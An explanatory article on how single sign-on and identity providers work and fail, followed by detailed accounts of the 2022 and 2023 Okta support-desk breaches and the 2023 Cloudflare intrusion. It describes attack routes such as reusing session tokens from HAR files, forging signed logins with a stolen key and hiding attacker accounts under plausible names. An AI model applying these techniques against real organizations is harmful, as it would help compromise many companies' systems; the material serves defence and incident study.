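# Identity and single sign-on providers as a route into many organizations

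## How single sign-on works and what a stolen login gives an attacker

Single sign-on (SSO) lets a person use one login for many separate applications. A service called an identity provider checks who the person is and confirms their identity to each application, so the applications do not need to keep their own passwords. Okta and Microsoft Entra ID are two of the main identity providers. Most companies, including AI laboratories, use SSO for their staff, and a small number of providers serve a great many of these companies. Each customer has its own area within the provider's service, called a tenant.

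With single sign-on, a thief who steals one employee's login may get into dozens of applications, and one who gets into the provider's systems may reach the applications of many companies. How far a theft reaches and how hard it is to undo depend on how the login works.

Calder Instruments, an invented example, makes laboratory scales and runs 200 applications, from email and payroll to the repository that holds its software. It uses Entra ID. Ines works in finance and has access to 40 of the 200 applications.

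### One login, step by step

The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the word "federation" for this kind of login. As NIST defines it, the application never checks the person's password or security key directly. It relies on a statement from the identity provider. In a draft report for the agency, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, set out the usual sequence in six steps. For Ines on a Monday morning it runs as follows:

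1. Ines opens the expense application in her browser.
2. The application finds no current session for her and redirects the browser to Entra ID.
3. Entra ID looks up Calder's rules for that application, which require a password and a second factor.
4. Ines types her password and approves a prompt on her phone. (Anything beyond the password makes this multi-factor authentication, or MFA.) Entra ID then issues a signed statement about her.
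5. Her browser carries the statement back to the expense application, which checks the signature and its own access rules.
6. The application lets her in. It also gives her browser a session token, usually a cookie, so that she does not have to log in again at every click.

The statement in steps 4 and 5 is a short piece of data. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require it to contain the issuer, the user, the application it is meant for, the time of issue, the period of validity, a unique number that prevents reuse, the time the user last actually logged in, and a signature covering all of these. Entra ID makes the signature with a secret signing key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. Only a holder of the signing key can make a valid signature.

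In the common design, the expense application does not check with Entra ID that Ines logged in. It accepts any statement that has a valid signature and the right contents. In other designs, every application consults a central record of live sessions, which makes it much easier to end someone's access. Galluzzo and Regenscheid note that such designs rarely work between separate organizations, and most of Calder's 200 applications belong to outside vendors.

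By the end of the sequence, Ines holds two session tokens, as Microsoft explains, one from Entra ID and one from the expense application. When she opens the payroll system ten minutes later, her browser is redirected again, but it already has the Entra ID token, so Entra ID issues a new statement without a prompt and she sees little more than a page reload. A thief who copies the expense application's token can read expense claims, while one who copies the Entra ID token can open all 40 of her applications without a sign-in prompt.

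### SAML, OpenID Connect and OAuth

Three standards carry most of this traffic, and their names come up constantly in accounts of breaches.

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is the oldest of them. It defines the format of the signed statement and how the browser delivers it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid consider it secure and proven but best suited to web applications, because it works poorly with phone apps and with programs that call other programs. Like SAML, OpenID Connect establishes who is logging in, but its lighter format suits those cases as well.

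OAuth handles permissions. Suppose Ines wants a receipt-scanning tool to search her mailbox for invoices. She approves a request on an Entra ID page, and the tool receives a token that lets it read her mail and nothing else, so she doesn't have to give it her password. OpenID Connect runs on top of OAuth, so one login can provide both a statement about Ines and a set of permissions. Calder probably needs all three standards, since some of its older applications accept only SAML.

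OAuth tokens come in two main kinds. An access token gives access to a particular resource and lasts about an hour at Microsoft. A refresh token is used to get new access tokens, and at Microsoft it lasts 90 days by default in most cases. According to Microsoft's overview of its tokens, the 90 days restart with every use, so a refresh token in regular use doesn't expire on its own. Entra ID also doesn't revoke the old refresh token when it issues a new one, so a thief with a copy and the rightful owner can both keep renewing their access.

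### Why companies put their logins in one place

SSO lets Calder set its MFA rule once for all 200 services. Without it, Calder would have a separate set of passwords for each service and would have to turn on MFA one service at a time, and some services would not offer it.

When Ines resigns, an administrator can disable one account to stop her from getting new tokens for any application that relies on Entra ID. Entra ID can also delete or deactivate her accounts inside the applications, through automatic runs that Microsoft says usually happen every 20 to 40 minutes. Some applications don't support this, so someone at Calder has to remember to remove her accounts from those by hand.

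The last reason is that the provider records every login in the same place and format. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases of token theft, only monitoring of account activity and cloud logs revealed the intrusion. Their report is about how signed tokens fail, yet they regard such tokens, or something like them, as almost unavoidable for a modern organization. That seems right, because a company that went back to 200 separate logins would replace one serious exposure with many weak passwords and forgotten accounts.

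The providers have grown very large as a result. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan (2026) put Entra's monthly users at one billion. Okta, which specializes in identity, took in $834 million in the quarter that ended on October 31, 2026, 12.4% more than a year before, according to EconoTimes' *Okta Shares Fall 9% After Mixed Fiscal 2027 Fourth-Quarter Outlook* (2026). The two figures measure different things and can't be compared, but either is large enough to explain an attacker's interest. Okta (2026) described itself in its March annual report as "a particularly attractive target to threat actors".

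### Theft of one user's session

The least valuable thing an attacker can steal is a single employee's session. Attackers do this with malware that copies cookies from a laptop, or with a fake login page that relays everything between the employee and the real page. The fake page captures the session token after the employee completes MFA.

MFA is therefore little help once a token is stolen. According to Microsoft's guide for investigators, the token already carries proof that the user met the login requirements, so Entra ID lets the thief in. MFA still stops the far more common attacks that rely on a password alone, which Microsoft puts at over 99% of the identity attacks it sees. On the same page, Microsoft estimates 39,000 token thefts a day, a figure from 2024. A company can also require a fresh login with MFA before a sensitive action, such as a change to bank details, and a thief with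 only a token cannot complete that login. Some newer tokens work only on the device that first received them.

Whether a new password ends the access is a surprisingly messy question. For the tokens that Entra ID itself issues, the answer depends on how the session began and on who changes the password. Microsoft's documentation on refresh tokens gives these outcomes, among others:

| Event | Browser session that began with a password | Browser session that began without one | Token held by a server-side application |
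|---|---|---|---|
| The password expires | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Ines changes her own password | Ends | Survives | Survives |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra admin center | Ends | Survives | Ends |
| An administrator revokes all her refresh tokens | Ends | Ends | Ends |

An employee who logs in with a passkey, which is safer than a password, may thus have a session that no password change will end. The server-side application also keeps its token if the administrator resets the password from the Azure portal instead of the Entra admin center. Other providers have similar gaps. At Auth0, a login service that Okta owns, a reset ends the user's sessions but leaves refresh tokens valid unless the customer adds code to revoke them, according to Auth0's *Revoke Refresh Tokens when a User Changes or Reset Password*.

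Only the step in the bottom row is dependable, and even that leaves some access open for a while. Access tokens the thief already holds keep working until they expire. CISA's *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), a playbook entry from the US cybersecurity agency, says that nobody can revoke them. Microsoft allows an exception for applications that support continuous access evaluation, which lets Entra ID cancel a token early. The cookies that applications issue themselves are a bigger gap. Entra ID cannot revoke the expense application's cookie, and the application may never send the browser back to Entra ID while that cookie lasts. To be sure the thief is out, Calder would have to end Ines's sessions in each of the 40 applications or wait for them to expire.

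### Theft of an administrator's session

An administrator's token is the same kind of token as Ines's, and a thief can steal it in the same way, but it lets the thief do more. Depending on the role, a Calder administrator can reset other people's passwords, register a new phone as somebody's second factor, create accounts, give those accounts access to any of the 200 applications, and relax the login rules. The thief's access can therefore extend beyond one person's applications to the rest of Calder's tenant, but not to the provider's other customers.

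An attacker with this level of access can register their own phone on the finance director's account and then pass every later MFA check as the finance director. The best protection is to require a fresh login whenever someone activates administrator powers, so that a stolen session alone is not enough to gain them. Microsoft recommends this for sensitive operations, with a login method that a fake page cannot relay.

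Resetting the administrator's password does not undo what the thief did before the reset. Microsoft's list of repairs includes disabling the affected accounts, revoking their tokens, resetting passwords, deleting any login methods and devices that the attacker added, removing suspicious mail rules, and reversing every change that a compromised privileged account made. Calder has to find those changes before reversing them.

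### Service accounts and OAuth applications

The easiest additions to miss belong to software. A service account is an account that a program uses, such as the job that copies Calder's sales figures into a database every night. No person is there to approve a prompt on a phone, so the account usually has no MFA. It logs in with a long secret stored in a configuration file, often for years. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that asking such an account to log in again is not always workable. They suggest judging its requests by other signs, such as whether they come from a registered machine and an approved network address, and whether they follow the expected pattern.

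An OAuth application is a program with its own permissions to data in a tenant. Ines's receipt scanner is a small example. Its maker keeps a refresh token on a server, and the token belongs in the right-hand column of the table above because the scanner can still read Ines's mail after she changes her password. An attacker who breaks into the maker's systems and copies the token can read her mail too.

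Administrators can also approve programs that act on their own behalf rather than a user's, such as a backup tool that reads every mailbox in the company. These programs log in with their own secrets, so resetting employee passwords doesn't affect them. If Calder reset every employee's password, the backup tool would still run that night, and so would a malicious program that an attacker had set up under an inconspicuous name. To end the access, someone has to withdraw the program's permissions or replace its secret. Replacing the secret also breaks every legitimate job that still uses the old one, so companies tend to put it off.

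### Theft of the provider's support or administrative tools

To help customers with locked accounts and broken logins, support staff at identity providers need tools that can access customers' tenants. An attacker who takes over a support worker's account, or the system that holds support cases, gets some of that access for every customer the tools cover.

What an attacker can do with a provider's support tool depends on the tool's permissions. If it can reset a customer's passwords or second factors, the attacker has almost as much control as an administrator's session would give in each tenant. A tool that shows only names and email addresses gives the attacker a list of people to deceive. Support cases can also contain live session tokens, because customers often help diagnose a fault by sending in a HAR file, a recording of a browser's traffic. An attacker who reads such a case can use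 the tokens to take over a customer's session, quite possibly an administrator's, without accessing the customer's network.

The provider protects its support desk with its own MFA, which Calder does not control. If the attacker uses the support tool to remove second factors from Calder accounts, Calder's MFA no longer protects those accounts. If the attacker has taken a session token from a support file, they can bypass MFA because the user has already completed it, as with any stolen session.

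Changing passwords at Calder may lock the attacker out of a particular account, subject to the exceptions in the table, but the attacker can reset that account again for as long as they control the tool. Calder may not know that it should act. Galluzzo and Regenscheid make the provider responsible for the core login systems and for issuing tokens, and the customer responsible for MFA settings and access rules. They warn that customers often can't see enough of outside services to spot a threat. In practice, Calder waits for the provider to notice the attack and report it.

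### Theft of the signing key or the login code

Every application in the example relies on the signature. Someone who holds the signing key can write a false statement that Calder's finance director logged in a minute ago with a password and a second factor, sign it, and present it to the payroll system. The signature is valid, so the payroll system opens a session without any involvement from the finance director or Entra ID. Attackers in the SolarWinds campaign, which came to light in December 2020, forged SAML statements this way to get past MFA.

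The reach of a stolen key depends on how many tenants accept it. If Calder ran its own login server and key, a thief could impersonate only people at Calder, but if the provider signs for all its customers with one key, the thief could get into every customer's applications. The NIST draft calls for providers to restrict each key to the smallest group they reasonably can. It also ties a key's working life to its reach, recommending replacement after 30 days at most for a key shared among tenants, three months for a single-tenant key, and a year for a key on a company's own premises. For the most sensitive government systems, it requires the key to stay inside a tamper-resistant hardware module. That makes the key hard to copy, though an attacker who controls the neighboring server might still be able to submit forged statements for signature.

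An attacker who can alter the provider's login code can achieve the same effect without stealing a key, by making the code issue statements for people who never logged in. An existing flaw in the code may also be enough. For example, if the code fails to check which tenant a token belongs to, a valid token from one customer can open another customer's data.

MFA at the provider does not stop this attack, because the forged statement replaces the whole login. MFA helps only where the application itself checks a security key before letting the user in. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe this arrangement for high-risk systems but expect few organizations to accept the inconvenience. Changing passwords does not help, because the attacker never used one.

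A compromised key also makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect and deal with, Galluzzo says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*. A forged login leaves no entry in the provider's log, so the best clue is probably a session in an application's log with no matching login at the provider. Calder would find that session only if it collected and compared both logs. Applications that fetch each statement directly from the provider, instead of accepting it from the browser, are more likely to detect a forgery.

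The remedy is to withdraw the key. The provider removes the public half from its published list, applications stop accepting signatures made with the key, and the provider destroys the remaining copies. Calder can do none of this if the key belongs to the provider. Withdrawing the key also doesn't close sessions that applications have already opened after accepting forged statements. Those sessions last until each application's own cookie expires or somebody ends them by hand, potentially in all 200 applications at Calder and in those of every other customer that accepted the key.

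## The breaches of Okta's customer support, 2022 and 2023

Attackers have twice reached Okta's customers through its support desk. In January 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ took control of a support contractor's computer. In September 2023, an attacker logged in to Okta's support case system and began downloading files. Okta said its login service kept working normally both times, but some of the files downloaded in 2023 contained live session tokens, which the attacker used to get into five customers' Okta tenants.

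Most public information about the breaches comes from Okta's statements, several of which it later revised, and from accounts of the 2023 breach that three customers published.

### A contractor's computer, January 2022

Okta pays outside companies to answer some of its support requests. One of them was Sykes, which the outsourcing firm Sitel had bought in September 2021. Sykes's support engineers did most of their work in SuperUser, a tool Okta built for basic management of customers' tenants. They also used Okta's Slack for chat and its Jira for tracking tasks.

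Lapsus$, which specialized in deceiving employees, also attacked Microsoft and Nvidia around the same time. Okta later reported that the group had used deception to gain access to a Sitel engineer's workstation, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023). Forensic investigators found that the group had access to Sitel's network from January 16 to 21.

According to a timeline Okta (2022) published that March, its security team first noticed a problem at 23:18 UTC on January 20, when it got an alert that someone in an unfamiliar location had added a password as a new way to log in to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt that followed, so the login failed. Within 70 minutes of the alert, Okta had ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account.

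Lapsus$ could also use remote desktop software, which lets a person see and control one computer from another, to operate the engineer's own machine. Because the engineer had already logged in to Okta, the attacker had no MFA prompt to pass. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a coffee shop.

Okta sent its evidence to Sitel at 18:00 UTC on January 21. Sitel hired a forensic firm, which investigated until February 28 and delivered its report to Sitel on March 10. Okta received a summary on March 17. Customers heard nothing until March 22, when Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's internal tools on the messaging service Telegram.

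### How 366 customers became two

In its first statement that day, Okta (2022) wrote that its service "has not been breached" and that customers had nothing to fix. It described the January incident as an unsuccessful attempt to take over an engineer's account, but also acknowledged that an attacker had access to an engineer's laptop for five days.

CRN's *‘Two Months Is Too Long’* reports that Lapsus$ responded on Telegram by asking how the attempt could count as unsuccessful when the group had logged in to a portal that could reset passwords and MFA for about 95% of Okta's clients. That evening, Okta conceded in a second statement that about 2.5% of its customers were potentially affected and that someone might have viewed or acted on their data.

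The next day Okta gave the number as 366 and explained its count. Because it did not yet know which tenants the attacker had opened, it had gone through more than 125,000 log entries and counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel employee had opened in SuperUser during the five days. The total therefore included every customer whose tenant Sitel had opened for ordinary support work, and Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) called it "overinclusive".

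The final figure came in April from a second forensic firm, this one hired by Okta. According to Okta's summary of the firm's report (Okta, 2022), the attacker controlled one workstation for 25 minutes on January 21 and opened two customers' tenants in SuperUser. The attacker also saw some information in Slack and Jira, but did not manage to change any settings, reset any passwords or second factors, or log in directly to an Okta account. The 25 minutes are compatible with the five days reported earlier, which cover Sitel's network rather than just the workstation with access to Okta.

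Okta gave the full report only to the customers it had originally counted, so everyone else has to rely on the summary. The figure of 366 customers was an upper limit, but it is still associated with the incident. CRN quoted Amit Yoran, the chief executive of the security firm Tenable, as saying that 366 customers "had their security compromised".

It is less clear whether Lapsus$ could have done much more with another hour. Okta said that support engineers could not create or delete users or download customer databases. They could trigger a password reset but could not choose the new password, so an attacker would also have needed the user's email account. This argument is sound for passwords but seems weaker for second factors, which the engineers could also reset. An attacker who already had a user's password, for example from an earlier leak, would have had little need for the email account.

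### Two months without a warning

Okta detected the attempted login in January and told customers in March. Tenable was an Okta customer, and Yoran wrote in an open letter that Okta should have disclosed the compromise either when it detected it or after a prompt investigation. He also objected that Okta had published no technical traces of the attack that customers could look for, and no advice on what to do. Misha Seltzer, the technology chief of the security firm Atmosec, said in VentureBeat's *Will Okta recover its cred after Lapsus$ breach* (2022) that affected customers needed to know so that they could investigate for themselves.

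A customer that had heard about the breach in January could have searched its Okta logs for password or MFA resets that its own staff had not requested. By March, some companies might no longer have had those logs. Cloudflare, whose network protects and speeds up websites, advised companies to keep their own copies of logs from outside services. Its security chief, Joe Sullivan, told Dark Reading (*Okta Wraps Up Lapsus$ Investigation, Pledges More Third-Party Controls*) that Cloudflare had too often suspected a risk and found it lacked the logs to check.

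Okta responded to the criticism in an FAQ released on March 25. According to The Record's *Okta apologizes for waiting two months to notify customers of Lapsus$ breach*, Okta admitted in the original text that it "made a mistake". It accepted that it was ultimately responsible for Sitel. Okta said that in January it knew only that it had blocked an attempt to take over one account and that Sitel had brought in investigators. It said it had not seen a risk to customers and acknowledged that it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, also conceded that the company should have acted faster on the summary it received on March 17, which did not contain the screenshots.

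Okta spent eight of the roughly nine weeks waiting for Sitel, which explains most of the delay but doesn't excuse it. Okta could have told customers in January that someone had tried to take over a support engineer's account and that an investigation was under way. The small final count is also a weak defense, because nobody knew in January that it would be small.

Yoran contrasted Okta with the security firm Mandiant, which had announced its own breach in December 2020 and soon traced it to SolarWinds. Mandiant was also the firm Sitel had hired, according to the independent researcher Bill Demirkapi, who posted a two-page timeline of the intrusion. VentureBeat's *Okta says document appears to be part of report on Lapsus$ breach* reported that Okta did not dispute that the document was genuine.

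In April Okta announced that it had stopped working with Sitel. It said it would manage all contractors' devices that had access to its support tools, so that it could investigate an incident without waiting for another company. It would also limit what support engineers could see in SuperUser and show customers more clearly when someone had used the tool in their tenant. The attacker in the 2023 breach got in through an Okta employee.

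### A saved password, September 2023

In the second breach, the attacker used a service account in Okta's support system that could view and update customers' cases. Okta's root-cause report, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), explains how the account's password probably leaked. An employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a work laptop, and the service account's username and password were saved to that personal Google account. Bradbury considers it most likely that the attacker broke into either the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices, but Okta did not establish which.

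Okta managed the laptop, but the browser could still copy a work password to an account that Okta did not manage. Dan Goodin, a security journalist at Ars Technica, thought that the employee's slip should not have been enough to cause a breach. In a passage quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), he wrote that Okta's senior people could have accepted logins to the service account only from certain network addresses, replaced its credentials regularly, and kept personal accounts off work machines. Restricting the addresses would probably have been enough, since the attacker would have been logging in from one that was not allowed, even with the correct password.

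The attacker had access from September 28 to October 17, 2023, and opened or downloaded files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of Okta's total. Some were HAR files, browser recordings that Okta's support staff routinely asked for, according to Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*. The attacker used session tokens from these files to take over sessions at five customers.

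Okta's timeline lists three customers, including 1Password and BeyondTrust, that reported suspicious activity before Okta warned anyone. Cloudflare says it also noticed the attack before it heard from Okta. 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare all published reports.

### 1Password, September 29

1Password, which makes a password manager, used Okta for its employees' logins. One of its IT workers had created a HAR file and uploaded it for a support request, as Okta had asked. Early on September 29, someone used the session recorded in that file to enter 1Password's Okta tenant with administrator rights.

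According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), the attacker first tried to open the IT worker's dashboard, but Okta blocked the attempt. The attacker then changed and activated a connection that let people log in to Okta through Google. Okta can rely on another identity provider to verify who a user is, so an attacker who controls such a provider can log in as other employees. Okta's support staff told 1Password that the activity resembled a known campaign in which attackers set up a second provider to impersonate staff.

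In the last recorded step, the attacker requested a list of administrators. Okta emailed the IT worker about the request, and the worker, who had not made it, alerted the security team. Without that email, the changed login connection might have stayed in place for some time. 1Password ended the activity and removed the connection. Over the weekend, it blocked logins through outside providers, shortened administrators' sessions and reduced the number of its most powerful accounts. The attacker returned on Monday, October 2, and tried to use the Google connection, but failed.

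Tracing the attack to its source took longer. 1Password's staff made a new HAR file, loaded its cookies into another browser and repeated the attack, which showed that the original file had contained everything the attacker needed. They then investigated who could have obtained that file. Logs supplied by Okta showed that Okta's support engineer had opened it only after the attack. 1Password tested the logs by downloading the file from the support case and confirming that the download appeared in them.

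That seemed to rule out the support desk. 1Password then mainly suspected malware on the worker's Mac, although a scan with a free tool had found nothing and the worker's other accounts showed nothing unusual. It also considered the hotel Wi-Fi the worker had used to upload the file, but rejected that explanation because the connection was encrypted. Okta's investigators also suspected malware or phishing at 1Password.

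On October 20, Okta confirmed that its support system was the source of the incident, according to *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (Canahuati, 2023). 1Password found no access to its users' data, and further logs from Okta later showed that 1Password's Google systems were also unaffected.

### The downloads that Okta's investigators missed

1Password's test failed because it covered only one of two ways to reach a file. A support engineer normally opens a case and clicks on an attachment, which creates a log entry of a particular type with an ID tied to that file. The attacker instead used the system's Files tab, where users could open files without opening a case. Opening the same file there created a different type of log entry with a different record ID.

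Okta's investigators started with the log entries linked to customers' support cases. They missed the attacker's downloads because the attacker had taken the files through the support system's Files tab, and the system recorded those downloads in entries that the investigators had no reason to connect with the cases. Bradbury's report gives the delay as 14 days, which matches the period from 1Password's report on September 29 to October 13.

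On October 13 BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the attacker had used. Okta could search the logs for it without knowing which case or file mattered. By October 16 the search had led Okta to the service account and to file downloads it had not seen before. Okta disabled the account on October 17.

1Password had also recorded a suspicious IP address, on September 29, and searching for it might have led Okta to the breach sooner. The companies' public accounts don't explain why nobody ran such a search at the start. The attacker may have used different addresses for different victims. Okta's first advisory lists more than 20, most of them belonging to commercial services that hide a user's location.

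### BeyondTrust, October 2

BeyondTrust sells software that protects powerful accounts, and its product raised some of the alarms in this case, so its report is partly an advertisement, but it is also the most detailed of the three reports. On October 2, an Okta support agent asked a BeyondTrust administrator for a HAR file to help with an unrelated problem. Within 30 minutes of the upload, someone with the cookie from that file connected from an IP address in Malaysia.

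BeyondTrust (2023) describes what the attacker tried next:

1. The attacker tried to open the administrator console. BeyondTrust allowed this only from a company-managed device with Okta's Verify app installed, so Okta refused.
2. The attacker requested a report on the state of users' passwords through the interface that the console itself uses behind the scenes.
3. The attacker tried the main dashboard and met a further login check.
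4. The attacker turned to Okta's official programming interface, or API, which lets software manage a tenant, and created an account called "svc_network_backup". The name imitated BeyondTrust's real service accounts.

The fourth step worked because the rule about managed devices protected the console but did not apply to commands sent through the API with a session cookie. Only Okta's general session policy covered those commands, and companies often set it less strictly. An attacker blocked from the console could still create a user. BeyondTrust's monitoring flagged several of these events, and its staff cut off the attacker and disabled the new account before anyone used it.

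Within a day, BeyondTrust came to believe, correctly, that Okta had been breached, while 1Password still suspected a laptop. BeyondTrust's administrator logged in with a hardware-backed method that a fake login page cannot relay, which ruled out the most common way of stealing a session. A search of the administrator's systems found no intruder, but it did find the HAR file, which administrators make only in exceptional circumstances and whose timing fitted a breach at Okta. On October 3 BeyondTrust asked Okta's support staff to pass the matter to Okta's security team, because it believed other customers might be at risk.

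Charlotte Wylie, Okta's deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company initially believed BeyondTrust's alert did not come from a breach of Okta's own systems. BeyondTrust repeated its case in calls on October 11 and 13. On October 13 it also received support logs from Okta, found discrepancies in them and asked for more. On October 19, Okta confirmed the breach, 17 days after BeyondTrust's first warning and three days after learning of the compromised account.

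Wylie also said that Okta believed the attacker to be one it had seen before, but declined to say who.

### Cloudflare, October 18

On October 17, Okta disabled the service account and cancelled the session tokens in all the HAR files it knew the attacker had taken. The next day, someone used a token from a Cloudflare support ticket.

Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the token belonged to an open session with administrator rights. The attacker used it to enter Cloudflare's Okta tenant and compromised two employee accounts there. Cloudflare gives few details of what the attacker did with them. Its security team noticed the activity as it happened, used the company's own access and monitoring products to work out how far the attacker had gone, and shut the attacker out before they could set up lasting access. The team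 found no effect on customer data or the network that serves customers.

Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta's notice arrived, and had already traced the token to Okta and contacted the company by then. In its public account, Cloudflare urged Okta to take every report of compromise seriously, tell affected customers promptly and require hardware keys throughout, including at outside support firms. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had said in March 2022 that the company was evaluating alternatives to Okta, but it was still a customer 19 months later.

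Cloudflare wrote that the attacker had access to Okta's support system until at least October 18, but Okta ended the access on October 17. A second problem with Okta's logs probably explains the conflict. On October 18 Okta discovered that the logs it had examined did not cover the attacker's final hours in the system. It ran the query again and found more stolen files. On October 19 it cancelled the tokens in those files and identified Cloudflare as the last of the five customers. The attacker most likely took Cloudflare's file before losing access and used the token before Okta knew that the file had been stolen.

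Cloudflare failed to replace some of the credentials that the attacker had stolen, and an intruder used them in November.

### The correction of November 29

On October 20 Okta said publicly that it had notified every affected customer, and that there was no impact on the Okta environment or support tickets of any customer it had not contacted. Its root-cause report on November 3 put the number of affected customers at 134.

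On November 29, Okta announced that the attacker had also downloaded a list of the names and email addresses of all users of the affected support system. It included people at nearly every company that used Okta for its employees' logins. The exceptions were customers in two high-security environments for the US government and military, which had a separate support system. Auth0's support system was also unaffected.

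The attacker had run the report at 15:06 UTC on September 28, the first day of the intrusion. Okta knew about the download but had misjudged its contents. According to Okta's *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing to US regulators, staff had recreated the attacker's reports to see what was in them. After November 3 they rechecked this work and noticed that one downloaded file was larger than their copy. The report template had filters that limited which users appeared, and the staff had left them on. Without the filters, the copy grew to nearly the size recorded in the logs.

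The report had columns for phone numbers, job roles, last logins and other details, but most were empty. It contained no passwords. For 99.6% of the people listed, the only contact details were a name and an email address, according to the filing; KrebsOnSecurity gave the share as nearly 97%. The same review found other reports with contact details for everyone who held an Okta certification, some customers of Okta's separate product for consumer logins, and some Okta employees.

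The support list of names and email addresses was more useful to an attacker than a search for IT administrators on LinkedIn, because many of the people on it were Okta administrators who logged in to the support system with the same accounts they used to run their companies' tenants. Anyone with the list knew whom to impersonate in a call to a company's help desk. A few weeks earlier, according to KrebsOnSecurity, attackers had broken into the casino companies Caesars and MGM by persuading employees to reset the MFA on Okta administrator accounts. Okta also disclosed that 94% of its customers required MFA for administrators, which left more than 1,000 companies where a phished password might be enough to get in.

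Okta warned customers about phishing, although it had no evidence that anyone was using the list. Most of them got that warning two months after the theft and almost six weeks after Okta had told them they were safe if it hadn't contacted them.

### Contacts, files and sessions

News reports on the 2023 breach give very different figures for its size, depending on what they count.

| What the attacker got | How many | What it allowed |
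|---|---|---|
| Contact details | Nearly all users of Okta's main support system | Targeted phishing and impersonation of administrators |
| Files from support cases | Files of 134 customers | Depends on the file; some HAR files held live session tokens |
| Hijacked sessions | 5 customers | Direct access to the customer's Okta tenant as the logged-in user |

The figure of 134 refers to customers, and Okta has not published the number of files. An Okta spokesperson gave the news site TechCrunch an early estimate of about 170, which refers to the customers that Okta notified in October. BeyondTrust wrote in a later post that the attacker had taken the details of "all 18,400 Okta customer support users". That looks like a count of Okta's customers, who numbered more than 18,800 at the end of October, and one customer can have many support users.

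The correction on November 29 changed only the first row of the table. No other customer is known to have had a session hijacked, and Okta's earlier figure of "less than 1%" of customers is still correct for those whose files were stolen.

### The outside review and Okta's changes

Okta hired the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg to check its findings. On an earnings call on November 29, recorded in Refinitiv's *Q3 2024 Okta Inc Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive Todd McKinnon said that Okta would share the finished report with customers "and publicly". In its closing notice, Okta offered the report to customers and partners but did not mention a public release. Okta also said in the notice that Stroz Friedberg had found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already determined. That is reassuring after so many revisions, but outsiders cannot see which logs the firm examined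 or how complete they were.

McKinnon told investors that Okta had put most of its security effort into its product and now had to put the same effort into the rest of the company, including its own applications, hardware and vendors. Both breaches fit that explanation, since neither attacker needed a flaw in the login service. Okta postponed most new products by about 90 days to do this security work.

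Some of the changes closed the route the attacker had used. Okta disabled the service account, blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops and added monitoring to the support system. It also changed how long the system keeps data and who can see it. According to Okta's help pages, by mid-2024 customers could add a colleague to a support case only if the colleague was an Okta administrator.

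Okta made other changes to make a stolen administrator session less useful. It introduced an option that makes administrators log in again when their session moves to a different network, and later added administrator rights that expire after use and MFA checks before high-impact actions. It also set administrators' sessions to end by default after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. The time limits would have done little to protect BeyondTrust, because the attacker arrived within half an hour of the upload. The network check looks more promising, because that attacker connected from Malaysia.

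BeyondTrust pointed out that customers had to turn on the network check themselves, and Cybersecurity Dive later quoted a similar complaint about Okta's new safeguards in general. A company that doesn't require MFA for its administrators seems unlikely to look for an optional session setting. Okta also advised customers to remove cookies and tokens from HAR files before sending them. This is sensible, but it leaves customers to clean up files that Okta's staff requested, and an attacker who steals a file needs only one missed session token to hijack a session.

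The breach did not drive customers away in large numbers. Okta gained a net 150 customers in the following quarter and ended it with about 19,000.

Attackers later tried a similar approach through a different vendor. They had stolen tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales chat tool that companies connect to their Salesforce accounts, and tried to use one to access Okta's Salesforce account. Okta reports in *The Salesloft incident* that it found the failed attempts in its logs.

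## The state intrusion into Cloudflare, November 2023

On November 14, 2023, four weeks after Cloudflare had shut an attacker out of its Okta tenant, someone began trying credentials exposed in the October breach, four of which still worked. The intruder spent nine days in some of Cloudflare's internal systems before an alert went off. They read internal documents and probably took source code. Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or the network that serves its customers.

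Most of the evidence comes from *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, an account by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince), technology chief (Graham-Cumming) and security chief (Bourzikas). They published it on February 1, 2024, the day after the security firm CrowdStrike finished an investigation commissioned by Cloudflare.

### The four credentials

After the October breach, Cloudflare set out to replace the thousands of credentials the attacker might have taken. It missed one service token, which a program presents to get through the company's access gateway, and three service accounts, because staff mistakenly thought they were unused.

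| Credential | What it opened |
|---|---|
| Moveworks service token | Remote access, through Cloudflare's gateway, to its Atlassian system |
| Smartsheet service account | Administrator rights in Jira, the bug tracker |
| Bitbucket service account | The system that holds Cloudflare's source code |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) service account | The cloud environment behind the Cloudflare Apps marketplace, with no access to the global network or sensitive customer data |

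Cloudflare ran Atlassian's Jira, Bitbucket and the wiki software Confluence itself. It had connected that system to Smartsheet, an online collaboration tool, and to a product from Moveworks, an AI startup. The token and the Smartsheet account were most dangerous together, because the token got the intruder through the gateway and the account gave administrator rights behind it. Prince and colleagues stress that none of the four vendors was at fault.

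### How the credentials leaked through Okta

No public source fully explains how a breach of Okta's support desk exposed Cloudflare's service accounts. Bradbury describes stolen session tokens but does not mention customers' service accounts. Prince and colleagues write only that the attacker gained access to "a set of credentials".

*Okta compromise (and HAR sanitizer for all) special edition* (Tomé and Zaman, 2023), a Cloudflare broadcast recorded two weeks before the November intrusion, comes closest to an explanation. Sourov Zaman, the company's incident response manager, said that the attacker took the HAR file on October 16, the day a Cloudflare administrator uploaded it, and used the session inside it two days later. One alert showed an IT administrator turning off MFA for another IT administrator. Around the same time, staff learned that a password management system had locked up.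 Cloudflare then replaced many credentials because, Zaman said, "their password manager might have been touched".

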